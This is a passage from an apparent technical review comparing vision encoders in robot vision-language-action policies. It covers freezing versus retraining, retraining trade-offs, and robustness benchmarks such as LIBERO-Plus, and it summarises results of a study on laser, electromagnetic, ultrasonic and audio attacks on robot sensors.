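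The gains from MAPS vary widely between models. On SimplerEnv tasks with new backgrounds and objects, MiniVLA-OFT, a small relative of OpenVLA-OFT, rose from 8.9 to 35.8 percent, and OpenVLA-OFT rose from 8.7 to 17.1 percent. MiniVLA-VQ, which selects movements from a learned codebook, rose only from 32.9 to 34.4 percent. On a real robot arm, MiniVLA-OFT trained on 600 demonstrations succeeded in 21 of 40 attempts at altered tasks with MAPS and 9 of 40 without it. Huang and colleagues suspect that the version without MAPS overfitted badly because there were so few demonstrations.

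They also compared MAPS with the half-frozen encoder, training on 90 LIBERO tasks and testing on the four other LIBERO groups. MAPS succeeded in 4.75 percent of attempts and the half-frozen encoder in 2.75 percent, or 3.75 percent with an additional copy of both encoders. With ten attempts at each of 40 tasks, that is 19, 11 and 15 successes out of 400. All three policies failed almost every attempt, so their ranking means little.

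### Conflicting results on freezing

All these remedies assume that retraining an encoder without restraint does harm. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, found that freezing the encoder does far more harm. They used the same simple method to turn nine VLMs into robot policies. Each policy receives a single image and the instruction, followed by one extra learned token, and a small network converts the language model's output for that token into the next movements. The policy gets no joint readings, so all its information about the scene comes through the encoder.

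Compared with training all the weights, freezing PaliGemma's encoder reduced the average number of consecutive CALVIN tasks the robot completed from 3.5 to 0.5 out of five, and lowered the success rate on SimplerEnv by 42 points. For the larger of two Qwen2.5-VL models, freezing the encoder reduced the CALVIN average by 1.2 tasks and the SimplerEnv success rate by 21 points. That model still had 7.6 billion trainable weights, twice as many as the smaller model has in total, but it did much worse than the smaller model with a trainable encoder. Freezing the table of word vectors hardly changed the results.

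Both benchmarks test the robot under distribution shift. The frozen encoders kept all of their general knowledge and the robots did worse anyway.

Huang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in freezing experiments they ran before designing MAPS. On SimplerEnv, freezing both encoders of MiniVLA-OFT raised the success rate from 13.5 to 20.0 percent on the trained tasks and from 8.9 to 15.0 percent on altered ones. Freezing only DINOv2 raised the rates to 30.5 and 33.6 percent, nearly as much as MAPS later did on the same model.

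The studies use the same four SimplerEnv tasks, in which the robot picks up a spoon, a carrot or an aubergine, or stacks a cube. Comparing the success rates shows where the disagreement comes from. The first four rows are from Zhang and colleagues and the last is from Huang and colleagues.

| Starting VLM or policy | Encoder | All weights trained | Encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | SigLIP | 55.3 | 13.3 |
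| Qwen2.5-VL, smaller version | Qwen vision transformer | 48.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, larger version | Qwen vision transformer | 46.8 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion parameters | Qwen vision transformer | 56.3 | 27.6 |
| MiniVLA-OFT | SigLIP and DINOv2, fused | 13.5 | 20.0 |

With a frozen encoder, all five policies succeed in 13 to 28 percent of attempts. Full training gives a success rate of around 50 percent in one study but 13.5 percent in the other, by Huang and colleagues. Their result therefore shows that freezing can improve on a poor training run, but not that a frozen encoder beats a well-trained one.

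Both studies started from VLMs with no robot training, so the starting checkpoint does not explain the difference. On SimplerEnv, both also gave the policy one camera image and no joint readings, so these inputs do not explain the difference there either.

The amount and variety of training data are a more likely cause. Zhang and colleagues trained on BridgeData V2, a broad collection of demonstrations from a real robot arm. Huang and colleagues say they used only the BridgeData V2 tasks that appear in the test. A narrow dataset teaches an encoder less and gives it more opportunity to learn shortcuts, so preventing the encoder from changing does little harm. Full training may also have failed because of its settings. MiniVLA-VQ has the same two encoders as MiniVLA-OFT, but Huang and colleagues trained it with a fifth of the learning rate and for half as many steps. It reached 44.0 percent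 with all weights free to change, and slightly less, 42.5 percent, when MAPS constrained the encoders. The two models also have different action heads, which could account for some of the gap.

The type of encoder may matter too. Huang and colleagues used a fused encoder, whose DINOv2 half may need less retraining to supply spatial detail. PaliGemma has only SigLIP, and it lost far more from freezing than the Qwen models did. However, no experiment has frozen a fused encoder and a caption-trained one within the same recipe. In LIBERO tests of VLA-Adapter, another small policy, freezing DINOv2 raised success on the training tasks from 83 to 89 percent, while freezing SigLIP lowered it to 73 percent. Freezing both gave the best result, 92 percent, which would be unexpected if SigLIP's tokens were unsuitable for control until retrained.

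A policy can perform well with a frozen encoder. Zhao and colleagues' policy with a frozen DINOv2 completed 97.5 percent of LIBERO tasks. But freezing can also fail, even when the encoder has already been trained on robot data. Kachaev and colleagues froze the encoder of the released OpenVLA, which had received such training, and got success rates of 1 to 5 percent. They attribute this to a mismatch between the encoder's fixed tokens and the rest of the model, which kept changing, but they did not test the explanation. Because the model's parts had already been trained together, such a complete collapse may have a cause specific to their set-up.

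### Action training before freezing

Freezing the encoder may reduce performance so much simply because web images contain few computer-rendered tabletops, and the encoder needs to adapt to the simulator's graphics. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation with Qwen3-VL and BridgeData V2, a dataset that contains only real images. They first trained the VLM to predict the recorded movements by answering questions with sequences of discrete codes. They did this once with the encoder trainable and once with only the language model trainable. They then built a policy from each version, keeping the encoder frozen during policy training.

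Without preparation, the frozen policy succeeded in 27.6 percent of SimplerEnv attempts. Preparing only the language model gave 28.0 percent, and preparing the encoder as well gave 45.7 percent. The encoder had seen no simulated images in either case, so unfamiliar graphics cannot be the main reason freezing lowers success. An encoder that has learned from recorded movements gives the rest of the policy more useful information, even if the encoder's weights are frozen afterward.

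Zhang and colleagues infer that features suited to describing images differ from those suited to controlling a robot. Their experiment is consistent with this, but the prepared encoder had both learned to predict movements and become familiar with thousands of views of a robot arm over a table, so either could explain the result. Training an encoder on captions of the same images would separate these effects. Another of their experiments indirectly supports their inference. Training VLMs to answer questions about robot scenes, including questions about distance and depth, did not improve the resulting policies' performance on CALVIN.

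When frozen, the prepared encoder still did worse than an unprepared encoder that was trained further, which succeeded in 56.3 percent of attempts. Preparing the encoder and then doing full training gave 59.4 percent, or about three more successes in 96 attempts. The preparatory step therefore has little demonstrated value for a developer who can train everything. It is more useful when the encoder has to stay fixed, for example because several robots share it.

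### Effects of retraining only the vision module

In all the studies so far, the language model either changed along with the encoder or had to adapt to a frozen one. The VLA-Retain benchmark isolates the encoder. Xu and colleagues took five robot models already fine-tuned on LIBERO and retrained only the encoder and projector, keeping the language model and action head fixed. They used LoRA, with 12,000 updates of 32 examples each. Each retraining was meant to fix one weakness. One version of each model trained on images from moved cameras and another on images with sensor noise, both from the LIBERO-Plus training data. Developers make the same kind of repair when they protect a robot by adversarial fine-tuning.

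The researchers then ran each model before and after retraining on the same 10,030 LIBERO-Plus episodes, which cover all seven disturbances. Let $S_d$ be the success rate under disturbance $d$, in percent, and let $\Delta_d$ be its change:

$$\Delta_d=S_d^{\text{after}}-S_d^{\text{before}}$$

The target gain is $\Delta_t$ for the disturbance $t$ that the training data contained. The mean off-target gain is the average change over the other six:

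$$G^{\text{off}}=\frac16\sum_{d\neq t}\Delta_d$$

Retraining on camera views raised X-VLA's success rate in episodes with a moved camera from 19.6 to 89.0 percent, a gain of 69.4 points on its target. Its other six results changed by an average of −4.6 points: +0.5 for the robot's starting state, −6.6 for the wording of instructions, −2.2 for lighting, −3.9 for background, −10.7 for sensor noise and −4.9 for object layout. OpenVLA-OFT gained 39.3 points on its target. Its other results changed by an average of +1.4 points (+0.3, +0.1, +1.0, +2.0, +7.9 and −2.8, in the same order). Nearly all of this average gain comes from sensor noise, since the other five changes roughly cancel out.

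| Robot model | Camera training: target | Camera training: off-target | Noise training: target | Noise training: off-target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | +39.3 | +1.4 | +19.8 | +0.3 |
| π0.5 | +22.0 | −0.3 | +10.2 | −1.3 |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | +2.6 | −5.2 | −1.9 | −2.5 |
| NORA-1.5 | +28.7 | −10.1 | +45.3 | −1.0 |
| X-VLA | +69.4 | −4.6 | +32.8 | −2.2 |

The mean off-target gain is negative in eight of the ten cases, and in six of them the 95 percent confidence interval is entirely below zero. These intervals account for the choice of tasks but not for variation between training runs, so Xu and colleagues repeated the camera training of X-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT with three random seeds on a smaller set of episodes. The off-target gain ranged from −7.1 to −4.0 points for X-VLA and from 1.2 to 3.8 points for OpenVLA-OFT.

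How much a model gains on the targeted condition does not predict the damage elsewhere. InternVLA-A1.5's gain from the camera training was too small to distinguish from zero, yet it lost 12.4 points when the robot started from an unusual position. Developers who tested only on LIBERO's standard tasks would miss both the wasted effort and the harm, because the model's success rate there moved only from 98.3 to 98.0 percent.

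Success with reworded instructions fell in nine of the ten cases, by 3.7 points on average, although the training did not change the language model. The likely reason is that the training slightly changed the tokens that the frozen language model receives for every image, including ordinary ones. The model can still carry out familiar instructions with these tokens, but it has less margin for error when the wording is new.

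OpenVLA-OFT is the only one of the five with a fused encoder and the only one with a positive off-target average in both settings. The models differ in too many other ways to attribute this result to the fused encoder. Xu and colleagues note that models with a larger share of their weights in the vision module tend to lose more (a rank correlation of −0.70), but with five models, a correlation of that size arises by chance fairly often.

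### How much is simple forgetting

A plain explanation for the off-target losses would be that retraining made the robots worse at everything. To check this, Xu and colleagues also ran each model on 2,000 episodes of the original LIBERO, without any disturbance. The success rate fell by at most 3.8 points in nine of the ten cases. The exception was NORA-1.5 after camera training, which lost 13.4 points. They then subtracted the change on original LIBERO from the change under each disturbance:

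$$R_d=\Delta_d-\big(S^{\text{after}}_{\text{original}}-S^{\text{before}}_{\text{original}}\big)$$

A negative $R_d$ means the robot's performance fell more under the disturbance than on the plain task. After this correction, all five camera-trained models and four of the five noise-trained ones still had a negative $R_d$ on at least one disturbance they were not trained on. Xu and colleagues therefore reject forgetting as a full explanation.

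Their criterion is lenient, since with six results per model at least one could easily fall below zero by chance. The averages are more informative. X-VLA lost 3.8 points on original LIBERO after camera training, so forgetting can account for most of its average off-target loss of 4.6 points, but not for the 10.7 points it lost under sensor noise. NORA-1.5 lost more on original LIBERO than it did off target on average. InternVLA-A1.5 is the strongest case for an effect separate from forgetting, because it lost 0.3 points on original LIBERO and 5.2 points off target.

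Even in that case, the data cannot distinguish damage to specific abilities from a general loss of precision that easy tasks conceal. The subtraction assumes that general damage lowers the success rate by the same number of points in every condition. But a robot that succeeds in 98 percent of plain episodes may be able to lose some precision and still succeed in them, so a slight loss would show first in harder episodes. InternVLA-A1.5 succeeded in only about half of the episodes with an unusual starting position, so it probably succeeded or failed narrowly in many of them.

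### Attempts to avoid the losses

When Xu and colleagues trained on the complete LIBERO-Plus training set with the same number of updates, every model did better overall than when trained on either disturbance alone. The overall change ranged from −2.1 points for InternVLA-A1.5 to +13.6 for X-VLA. However, each model still got worse under at least one disturbance, and the gains for moved cameras were smaller than with camera images alone.

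Moving the weights part of the way back to their original values, as in *ReVLA* but without further training, was the most dependable method. With $\alpha=0.75$, which keeps three quarters of the change in the weights, X-VLA's target gain fell from 69.4 to 59.8 points and its average off-target loss disappeared. OpenVLA-OFT's target gain fell by 2.4 points and its off-target average rose to +2.3. The method requires only a weighted average of two sets of weights, but Xu and colleagues tried it on only these two models.

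Training only one component had mixed results. For X-VLA, training only the encoder kept the full target gain and did slightly less damage elsewhere than training the encoder and projector together. Training only the projector halved the target gain and did more damage elsewhere, so changing a smaller module is not necessarily safer. For OpenVLA-OFT, training both together worked best.

Xu and colleagues also tried penalizing changes in the image tokens. During training, a frozen copy of the original encoder and projector processes the same images, and the loss grows as the new tokens move away from the old ones, with more weight on the features that matter most for the action. X-VLA kept 62.7 points of its target gain and improved by 1.2 points on average under the other disturbances, its best overall result. With the same settings, OpenVLA-OFT's target gain shrank to 13.6 points, and its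 success under the other disturbances fell by 23.1 points on average. A penalty that holds tokens near their old values should at worst prevent the model from learning anything new, so a collapse this large suggests that the penalty was badly scaled for OpenVLA-OFT and disrupted training. Testing a range of penalty strengths could confirm this.

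## Comparisons of released robot models under changed conditions

Researchers can also compare robot models without training anything, by running the released versions through the same altered scenes. This covers many more models than swapping encoders does, and these are the models people download and use. But released models differ in almost everything, from their robot data to their number of cameras. Comparing how far apart models with the same encoder design score helps researchers judge how much of a gap in robustness the encoder could explain.

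### Eleven policies on LIBERO-Plus

LIBERO-Plus changes one condition at a time in the 40 LIBERO tasks.

| Disturbance | What changes | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Camera view | distance of the camera (up to twice the original), its position around the scene, or its direction by 2 to 10 degrees | 1,599 |
| Robot's starting state | joint angles of the arm | 1,550 |
| Wording | a language model rewrites the instruction, for example with irrelevant chatter or descriptions in place of names | 1,537 |
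| Lighting | colour, direction, highlights or shadows | 1,142 |
| Background | textures of the walls, table or floor | 1,076 |
| Sensor noise | motion blur, poor focus, zoom blur, fog, or distortion as through textured glass | 1,601 |
| Object layout | extra objects, or a new position for the target object | 1,525 |

The camera changes affect only the third-person camera, which views the scene from outside. A wrist camera, if the robot has one, stays where it was in training. The "noise" is mostly blur and includes no random speckle, so it tests something different from the Gaussian noise used in many encoder tests.

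The benchmark started with 14,000 altered tasks and excludes those that all or most of its baseline models solved. The remaining tasks are therefore harder than a random sample. Because the filtering removed many tasks the baselines could solve, it also puts them at a slight disadvantage against later models such as π0.5, whose results were not used in the filtering.

The table gives success rates in percent from *LIBERO-Plus*. UniVLA learns a vocabulary of movements from video, WorldVLA predicts the next camera image as well as movements, and RIPT-VLA is OpenVLA-OFT trained further by trial and error. π0-FAST is a version of π0 that outputs movements in a compact code. The OpenVLA-OFT variant marked "w" has no wrist camera, and the one marked "m" is a single model for all four LIBERO groups.

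| Policy | Vision encoder | Camera | Lighting | Background | Noise | Start | Wording | Layout | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | SigLIP and DINOv2 | 0.8 | 8.1 | 34.8 | 15.2 | 3.5 | 23.0 | 28.5 | 15.6 |
| UniVLA | SigLIP and DINOv2 | 1.8 | 69.0 | 81.0 | 21.2 | 46.2 | 69.6 | 31.9 | 42.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT "w" | SigLIP and DINOv2 | 10.4 | 76.8 | 93.6 | 49.9 | 38.7 | 70.5 | 69.9 | 55.8 |
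| OpenVLA-OFT "m" | SigLIP and DINOv2 | 55.6 | 92.7 | 91.0 | 78.6 | 21.7 | 81.0 | 68.7 | 67.9 |
| RIPT-VLA | SigLIP and DINOv2 | 55.2 | 88.4 | 91.6 | 73.5 | 31.2 | 77.6 | 74.2 | 68.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | SigLIP and DINOv2 | 56.4 | 88.7 | 93.3 | 75.8 | 31.9 | 79.5 | 74.2 | 69.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on disturbed scenes | SigLIP and DINOv2 | 92.8 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 89.3 | 30.3 | 85.8 | 77.6 | 79.5 |
| π0 | SigLIP | 13.8 | 85.0 | 81.4 | 79.0 | 6.0 | 58.8 | 68.9 | 53.6 |
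| π0-FAST | SigLIP | 65.1 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 74.4 | 21.6 | 61.0 | 68.8 | 61.6 |
| NORA | Qwen2.5-VL vision transformer | 2.2 | 45.7 | 58.6 | 12.8 | 37.0 | 65.1 | 62.1 | 39.0 |
| WorldVLA | VQ-GAN, which turns images into discrete codes | 0.1 | 43.7 | 17.1 | 10.9 | 27.9 | 41.6 | 38.0 | 25.0 |

Policies with the fused encoder have both the lowest and the highest overall score, 64 points apart. Some of that gap reflects differences in general skill, since OpenVLA completes only 76.5 percent of the ordinary LIBERO tasks and OpenVLA-OFT completes 97.1 percent. But this 21-point difference is much smaller than the 54-point difference between them on LIBERO-Plus.

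When the camera moves, a model's number of cameras predicts its success better than its encoder does. OpenVLA, NORA, WorldVLA and the "w" variant all use only the third-person view. They process images in three different ways, and none succeeds in more than 10.4 percent of these episodes. The developers also replaced the third-person picture with a black frame. Three models with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43 to 67 percent of attempts, and their success rate fell to almost zero only when both pictures were black.

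Some of the failures have little to do with what the encoder can perceive. Adding unfamiliar objects barely lowered the success rates of several policies, but moving the target lowered them a lot, which suggests that the policies had partly memorised where to reach. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero. In one attempt, the robot was supposed to fetch the butter but picked up the alphabet soup, as in the original task. A better encoder would not help a policy that reaches for the same object whichever one the instruction names.

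The single disturbances also make the policies look more robust than they would be in a real room, where several things change at once. The developers tested this on OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of disturbances and 2,000 trials per condition. Let $s_{ab}$ be the success rate, where $a$ and $b$ are 1 if the first or second disturbance is present and 0 otherwise. Their measure is a covariance among successful trials, and it simplifies to

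$$\Delta=\frac{s_{11}s_{00}-s_{10}s_{01}}{(s_{00}+s_{01}+s_{10}+s_{11})^2}.$$

The gap is zero if each disturbance multiplies the success rate by its own factor. For example, if one disturbance lowers success from 100 to 60 percent and another lowers it from 100 to 80 percent, the two together should lower it to 48 percent. The measured gaps were consistently negative, so pairs of disturbances lowered success more than their separate effects predict. The developers attribute this to entangled representations, but the test measures the whole policy, so it cannot show whether the entanglement is in the encoder.

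### Five models before retraining

The VLA-Retain benchmark adds newer models. Xu and colleagues also published the five models' scores from before the retraining.

| Robot model | Vision encoder | Camera | Lighting | Background | Noise | Start | Wording | Layout | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVLA-A1.5 | Qwen3.5 vision transformer | 80.8 | 96.4 | 98.6 | 93.7 | 53.0 | 87.0 | 84.3 | 83.7 |
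| π0.5 | SigLIP | 70.7 | 95.4 | 94.4 | 86.5 | 75.5 | 85.7 | 86.6 | 84.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | SigLIP and DINOv2 | 55.2 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 72.8 | 25.2 | 86.5 | 70.8 | 68.3 |
| X-VLA | DaViT | 19.6 | 96.7 | 95.1 | 60.9 | 88.1 | 73.0 | 68.7 | 69.3 |
| NORA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL vision transformer | 6.0 | 61.4 | 75.7 | 16.0 | 44.8 | 70.0 | 73.4 | 47.4 |

The five models score within four points of each other on standard LIBERO, but the gap between the best and worst grows to 75 points when the camera is moved. Their ranking also depends on the type of disturbance. X-VLA ranks second to last with a moved camera but first with an unusual starting position, where it beats OpenVLA-OFT by 63 points. Under new lighting, four of the five models score nearly the same.

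It is unclear whether NORA-1.5's encoder causes its poor performance with moved cameras and blur. The older NORA uses the same encoder and also does badly with both, but it has no wrist camera, which would explain its trouble with moved cameras at least as well as the encoder would. The same explanation remains open for NORA-1.5, because Xu and colleagues do not report which cameras their five models use. UniVLA has almost the same two weaknesses with a completely different encoder. InternVLA-A1.5 has a newer encoder from the same Qwen series as NORA-1.5's and comes first on both disturbances, but it also differs from NORA-1.5 in its training data and action head.

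A model's overall score for a single disturbance can hide large differences between tasks. With changed lighting, NORA-1.5 succeeds in 90.8 percent of the episodes in LIBERO's spatial group but only 26.6 percent in its object group. Its encoder may handle poorly lit bowls better than poorly lit food packets, or one group may allow less precise grasps. In either case, whether the encoder can be called robust to lighting depends on the task.

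Results on a second benchmark support the same point. RoboTwin 2.0-Plus applies the same seven kinds of disturbance to two-arm tasks. *ΔWAM* (2026), a paper on a policy that learns partly by predicting video, lists results for π0.5 and X-VLA on both benchmarks. With changed lighting, π0.5 scores higher than X-VLA on LIBERO-Plus (96.9 against 88.2 percent) but lower on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus (49.6 against 63.1 percent). Anyone using these scores to compare the models' vision encoders, SigLIP and DaViT, would therefore reach opposite conclusions on the two benchmarks.

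### Pairs of models with the same encoder design

Models that share an encoder design show how much the rest of the policy can matter. The pairs below all come from LIBERO-Plus. Each cell gives the success rate of the first model and then of the second. The figures for π0.5 and the repeated π0 run are from ΔWAM, which credits them to an earlier robustness study, *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?*

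| Pair | Shared encoder | All disturbances | Camera view | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT | SigLIP and DINOv2 | 15.6 / 69.6 | 0.8 / 56.4 | wrist camera, joint readings, action head, fine-tuning recipe |
| OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT "w" | SigLIP and DINOv2 | 15.6 / 55.8 | 0.8 / 10.4 | joint readings, action head, fine-tuning recipe |
| OpenVLA-OFT, OpenVLA-OFT "w" | SigLIP and DINOv2 | 69.6 / 55.8 | 56.4 / 10.4 | wrist camera, separate training run |
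| OpenVLA-OFT "m", version trained on disturbed scenes | SigLIP and DINOv2 | 67.9 / 79.5 | 55.6 / 92.8 | training data |
| π0, π0-FAST | SigLIP | 53.6 / 61.6 | 13.8 / 65.1 | action head and code for movements |
| π0, π0.5 | SigLIP | 53.6 / 85.7 | 13.8 / 75.4 | robot data, training recipe |
| π0, later run of π0 | SigLIP | 53.6 / 69.4 | 13.8 / 61.0 | unexplained |

OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT start from the same robot training on about 970,000 demonstrations, so their original robot data cannot explain the gap. The benchmark's developers trained the "w" variant from OpenVLA with OpenVLA-OFT's standard settings but only the third-person camera, which roughly separates the effect of the wrist camera from that of the other changes. Overall, "w" scores 40 points higher than OpenVLA, and adding the wrist camera brings another 14. With a moved camera, however, the wrist camera accounts for 46 of the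 56 points.

Most of OpenVLA's trouble with new lighting must come from something other than its lack of a wrist camera, such as its action head or its fine-tuning. The developers attribute these failures to the missing camera, because a close-up view changes less when a lamp moves. But the "w" variant has no wrist camera either, and it succeeds in 76.8 percent of these episodes, against 8.1 percent for OpenVLA. The wrist camera does help, as OpenVLA-OFT reaches 88.7 percent with one.

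π0 and π0.5 both take their encoder from PaliGemma. π0.5 extends π0's training with a wider mix of data, and its overall score on LIBERO-Plus is 32 points higher. However, the size of this gain depends on which result for π0 is right. The later run of π0 scored 16 points more than the first overall and 47 points more with a moved camera, and ΔWAM does not explain what changed. The later result would halve π0.5's lead. It would also remove nearly all of π0-FAST's advantage with moved cameras, which had looked like an effect of the action code.

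Results for other models vary less between publications. Three publications report 84.0, 84.6 and 85.7 percent for π0.5, and two report 69.3 and 71.4 percent for X-VLA. A gap of two or three points between released models is therefore too small to interpret, and the π0 case shows that even a large gap can come from the setup of the run.

Replacing DINOv2 with V-JEPA 2.1 in PAVE changed the LIBERO-Plus score by 5 points. Most pairs in the table differ by more than that without a change in encoder design.

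### Does the routing of the signal matter more than the encoder?

Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, argue that robustness depends on how the VLM's signal reaches the rest of the policy. They compare two small policies that keep their encoders frozen. OTTER picks out the image tokens that match the instruction, joins them with the words and the robot's joint readings, and passes everything to a transformer as one sequence. Their own model, w²VLA, keeps the kinds of information apart. It starts from the recent joint readings and adjusts them in three steps, with image tokens from DINOv3, then with a map of where the named object is, and finally with a vector for the skill, such as "rotate". The last two steps have the form

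$$h'=\gamma(\sigma)\odot h+\beta(\sigma),$$

where $h$ is the policy's internal state, $\sigma$ is the map or the skill vector, and small networks compute the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$. The map normally comes from MetaCLIP2, a caption-trained encoder. It compares each image token with the vector for the object's name and gives the most weight to the best matches.

On LIBERO-Plus, w²VLA scored 69.7 percent, a drop of 18.8 points from its score in undisturbed scenes. OTTER with MetaCLIP2 scored 51.4 percent, a drop of 25.8 points. Tsagkas and colleagues attribute the 7-point difference between the drops to the routing, since both policies use the same VLM.

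The comparison does not support this conclusion, because the two policies did not really share a visual signal. MetaCLIP2 could not find the objects in LIBERO's computer graphics. In the ten tasks of the object group, the best-matching square did not coincide with the target in any of 3,775 steps. For this experiment, Tsagkas and colleagues therefore took the objects' true positions from the simulator, which they say makes the result an upper bound. As a result, w²VLA got its view of the scene from DINOv3 and the simulator, while OTTER depended on MetaCLIP2.

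The 7 points also come entirely from the wording of instructions. OTTER lost 56.6 points when instructions were reworded, but new wording could not affect w²VLA because a separate language model had already translated each instruction into a fixed command. Averaged over the other six disturbances, w²VLA lost 22.0 points and OTTER lost 19.1.

Most of w²VLA's loss came from the moved camera, which reduced its success rate from 88.6 to 9.8 percent, while OTTER kept 49.1 percent. The w²VLA policy had learned to translate a position in the image directly into an arm movement, which works only for the original camera position. After the camera moved, the map still marked the right object, but the same position in the image corresponded to a different place on the table. This failure is better evidence that routing matters than the 7-point gap, because w²VLA failed even though it was given perfect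 information about where the object was in the image.

A trial on a real arm also supports the general idea. The robot learned to put a corn cob on a plate and an aubergine in a bowl, and then had to do the reverse. Each attempt earned up to three points, for the right object, the right movement and completing the task. The full w²VLA earned 94.4 percent of the points. It earned 55.6 percent with the same encoders but the location and skill steps in the opposite order, and 58.3 percent when the researchers no longer hid the DINOv3 tokens in half of the training examples. OTTER and π0.5 earned 25.0 and 27.8 percent. Across all four of the study's scenarios, these two usually reached for the right object, so they had recognised it, but then repeated the movement they had learned for it. The trial included few attempts and tested new combinations of known skills rather than disturbed images.

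Another scenario added three to five objects to the table. MetaCLIP2's maps of these real scenes still marked the right object clearly, but w²VLA made proper contact with it in 66.7 percent of attempts, down from 100 percent. The arm sometimes closed its gripper in mid-air.

Tsagkas and colleagues also ran something close to a controlled comparison of encoders by training OTTER on LIBERO once with CLIP and once with MetaCLIP2, although the MetaCLIP2 version had more trainable weights. That version scored 6.0 points higher in undisturbed scenes but only 2.0 points higher on average across the seven disturbances. Its lead was largest when the camera was moved (49.1 against 43.2 percent), and it did worse than the CLIP version under sensor noise (60.4 against 63.8 percent). Both encoders learned from captions, so switching to an encoder trained in a different way might have a larger effect.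 OTTER with MetaCLIP2 completed 98.8 percent of the tasks in the undisturbed object group, even though MetaCLIP2's word matching never found the target in those tasks. The policy had evidently learned to use either other information in the tokens or the objects' usual positions.

### Interference with cameras and microphones

*Phantom Menace*, by Lu, Chen and colleagues, studies deliberate attacks that interfere with the robot's sensors from outside and need no access to the model. Six of the eight attacks affect the cameras. Lasers can blind a camera or paint coloured stripes across its picture, a projector can add false shapes to the scene, and electromagnetic interference can discolour the picture or cut it up and rejoin the pieces wrongly. Ultrasound can confuse a camera's image stabiliser so that it blurs a steady picture. The other two attacks drown out the user's spoken instruction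 or add a false one.

The researchers recorded or modelled the effect of each attack and applied it at three strengths to four models in the LIBERO simulator. They then fine-tuned the models on an hour of demonstrations of picking up and placing blocks, and attacked a real arm. The table gives the success rate in percent under the strongest simulated version of each attack, averaged over the four LIBERO groups, followed by the number of successes in ten attempts on the real arm.

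| Interference | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 / 5 | 97 / 8 | 94 / 10 | 86 / 10 |
| Blinding laser | 0 / 0 | 48 / 0 | 53 / 0 | 61 / 0 |
| Projected light | 39 / 0 | 93 / 1 | 91 / 1 | 84 / 0 |
| Electromagnetic colour stripes | 46 / 0 | 96 / 0 | 93 / 6 | 84 / 0 |
| Electromagnetic truncation | 2 / 0 | 66 / 0 | 76 / 0 | 76 / 0 |
| Laser colour stripes | 6 / 0 | 83 / 0 | 76 / 3 | 78 / 0 |
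| Ultrasonic blur | 0 / 0 | 45 / 0 | 61 / 1 | 68 / 0 |

In the simulator, OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT again differ widely despite their shared encoder design, averaging 16 and 72 percent over the six camera attacks. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 have different encoders but are only about three points apart. Lu and colleagues attribute the more robust models' results to their additional cameras and, for OpenVLA-OFT, to its joint readings as well. They also suspect that π0 and π0-FAST have memorised the connection between scene and movement and can therefore finish a task that they can barely see. This would work in LIBERO because its scenes vary so little.

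The effect of an attack also depends heavily on the task. With the strong blinding laser, OpenVLA-OFT completed 87.8 percent of the spatial tasks but only 5.6 percent of the object tasks.

On the real arm, the advantage of the newer models almost disappeared. Under camera attack, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded once in 60 attempts and π0-FAST never did. π0 succeeded 11 times, although it has the same encoder design as π0-FAST. The attacks can stop a robot both in simulation and in reality, but how well each model copes differs between the two, although Lu and colleagues describe the results as closely aligned. π0-FAST succeeded in 84 percent of simulated attempts with projected light and in none of ten real ones. Ten failures in a row would be very unlikely if its true success rate were above about 30 percent. The attacks may be stronger in reality, or the models may have had less margin for error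 after only an hour of demonstrations.

The microphone attacks bypass the vision encoder, and they change how the models rank. A false spoken instruction left OpenVLA-OFT with an average success rate of 2 percent in the simulator and π0 with 78 percent. With no intelligible instruction, the rates were 62 percent for OpenVLA-OFT and 18 percent for π0. A single figure for robustness to sensor attacks would combine these results with those from the visual attacks.

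### What a model's score says about its encoder

To see why these comparisons cannot rank encoders, suppose that the score of model $m$ is the sum of two parts,

$$S_m=e_{v(m)}+r_m,$$

where $e_{v(m)}$ is the contribution of its encoder $v(m)$ and $r_m$ is the contribution of everything else. In VLA-Retain, each of the five models has a different encoder. Any values at all for the encoders' contributions would fit the results, because $r_m$ can make up the difference. Only models that share an encoder give any information about the size of $r_m$, and among the seven policies with SigLIP and DINOv2 the scores vary by 64 points. The overall gap between the best and worst of the five VLA-Retain models is 37 points, so differences outside the encoder design could easily account for all of it. The real relationship is probably not a simple sum either, since an encoder may suit one action head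 better than another.

Models that share an encoder design may still have different encoder weights, because fine-tuning can change them. Some of the gap between two such models may therefore come from the encoder. For example, retraining only the vision module repaired most of X-VLA's weakness with moved cameras. The shared-encoder pairs are good evidence that the choice of encoder does not by itself determine how robust a robot will be, but they do not show that the encoder's final weights are unimportant.

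High scores are more informative about an encoder than low ones. π0.5 succeeded in 70.7 percent of the episodes with a moved camera, so SigLIP's tokens and the joint readings together must have contained the information needed for those tasks. X-VLA's result after retraining shows that DaViT can also supply such information, even though X-VLA originally scored only 19.6 percent. However, a policy can succeed by using an undisturbed wrist view even if its encoder extracts little useful information from the disturbed one.

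The scores are more useful for choosing a complete model. InternVLA-A1.5 is a much safer choice than X-VLA if people are likely to knock the camera, but X-VLA is better if the arm often starts from unusual positions, at least on tasks like those in LIBERO.

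## Attacks computed from the encoder's weights

A computed attack is fitted to a particular model, unlike blur, dim light or a laser pointed at the lens, which degrade the image in the same way for every model. Attackers can compute one from the weights of a public encoder such as SigLIP, even when the rest of the robot policy is secret.

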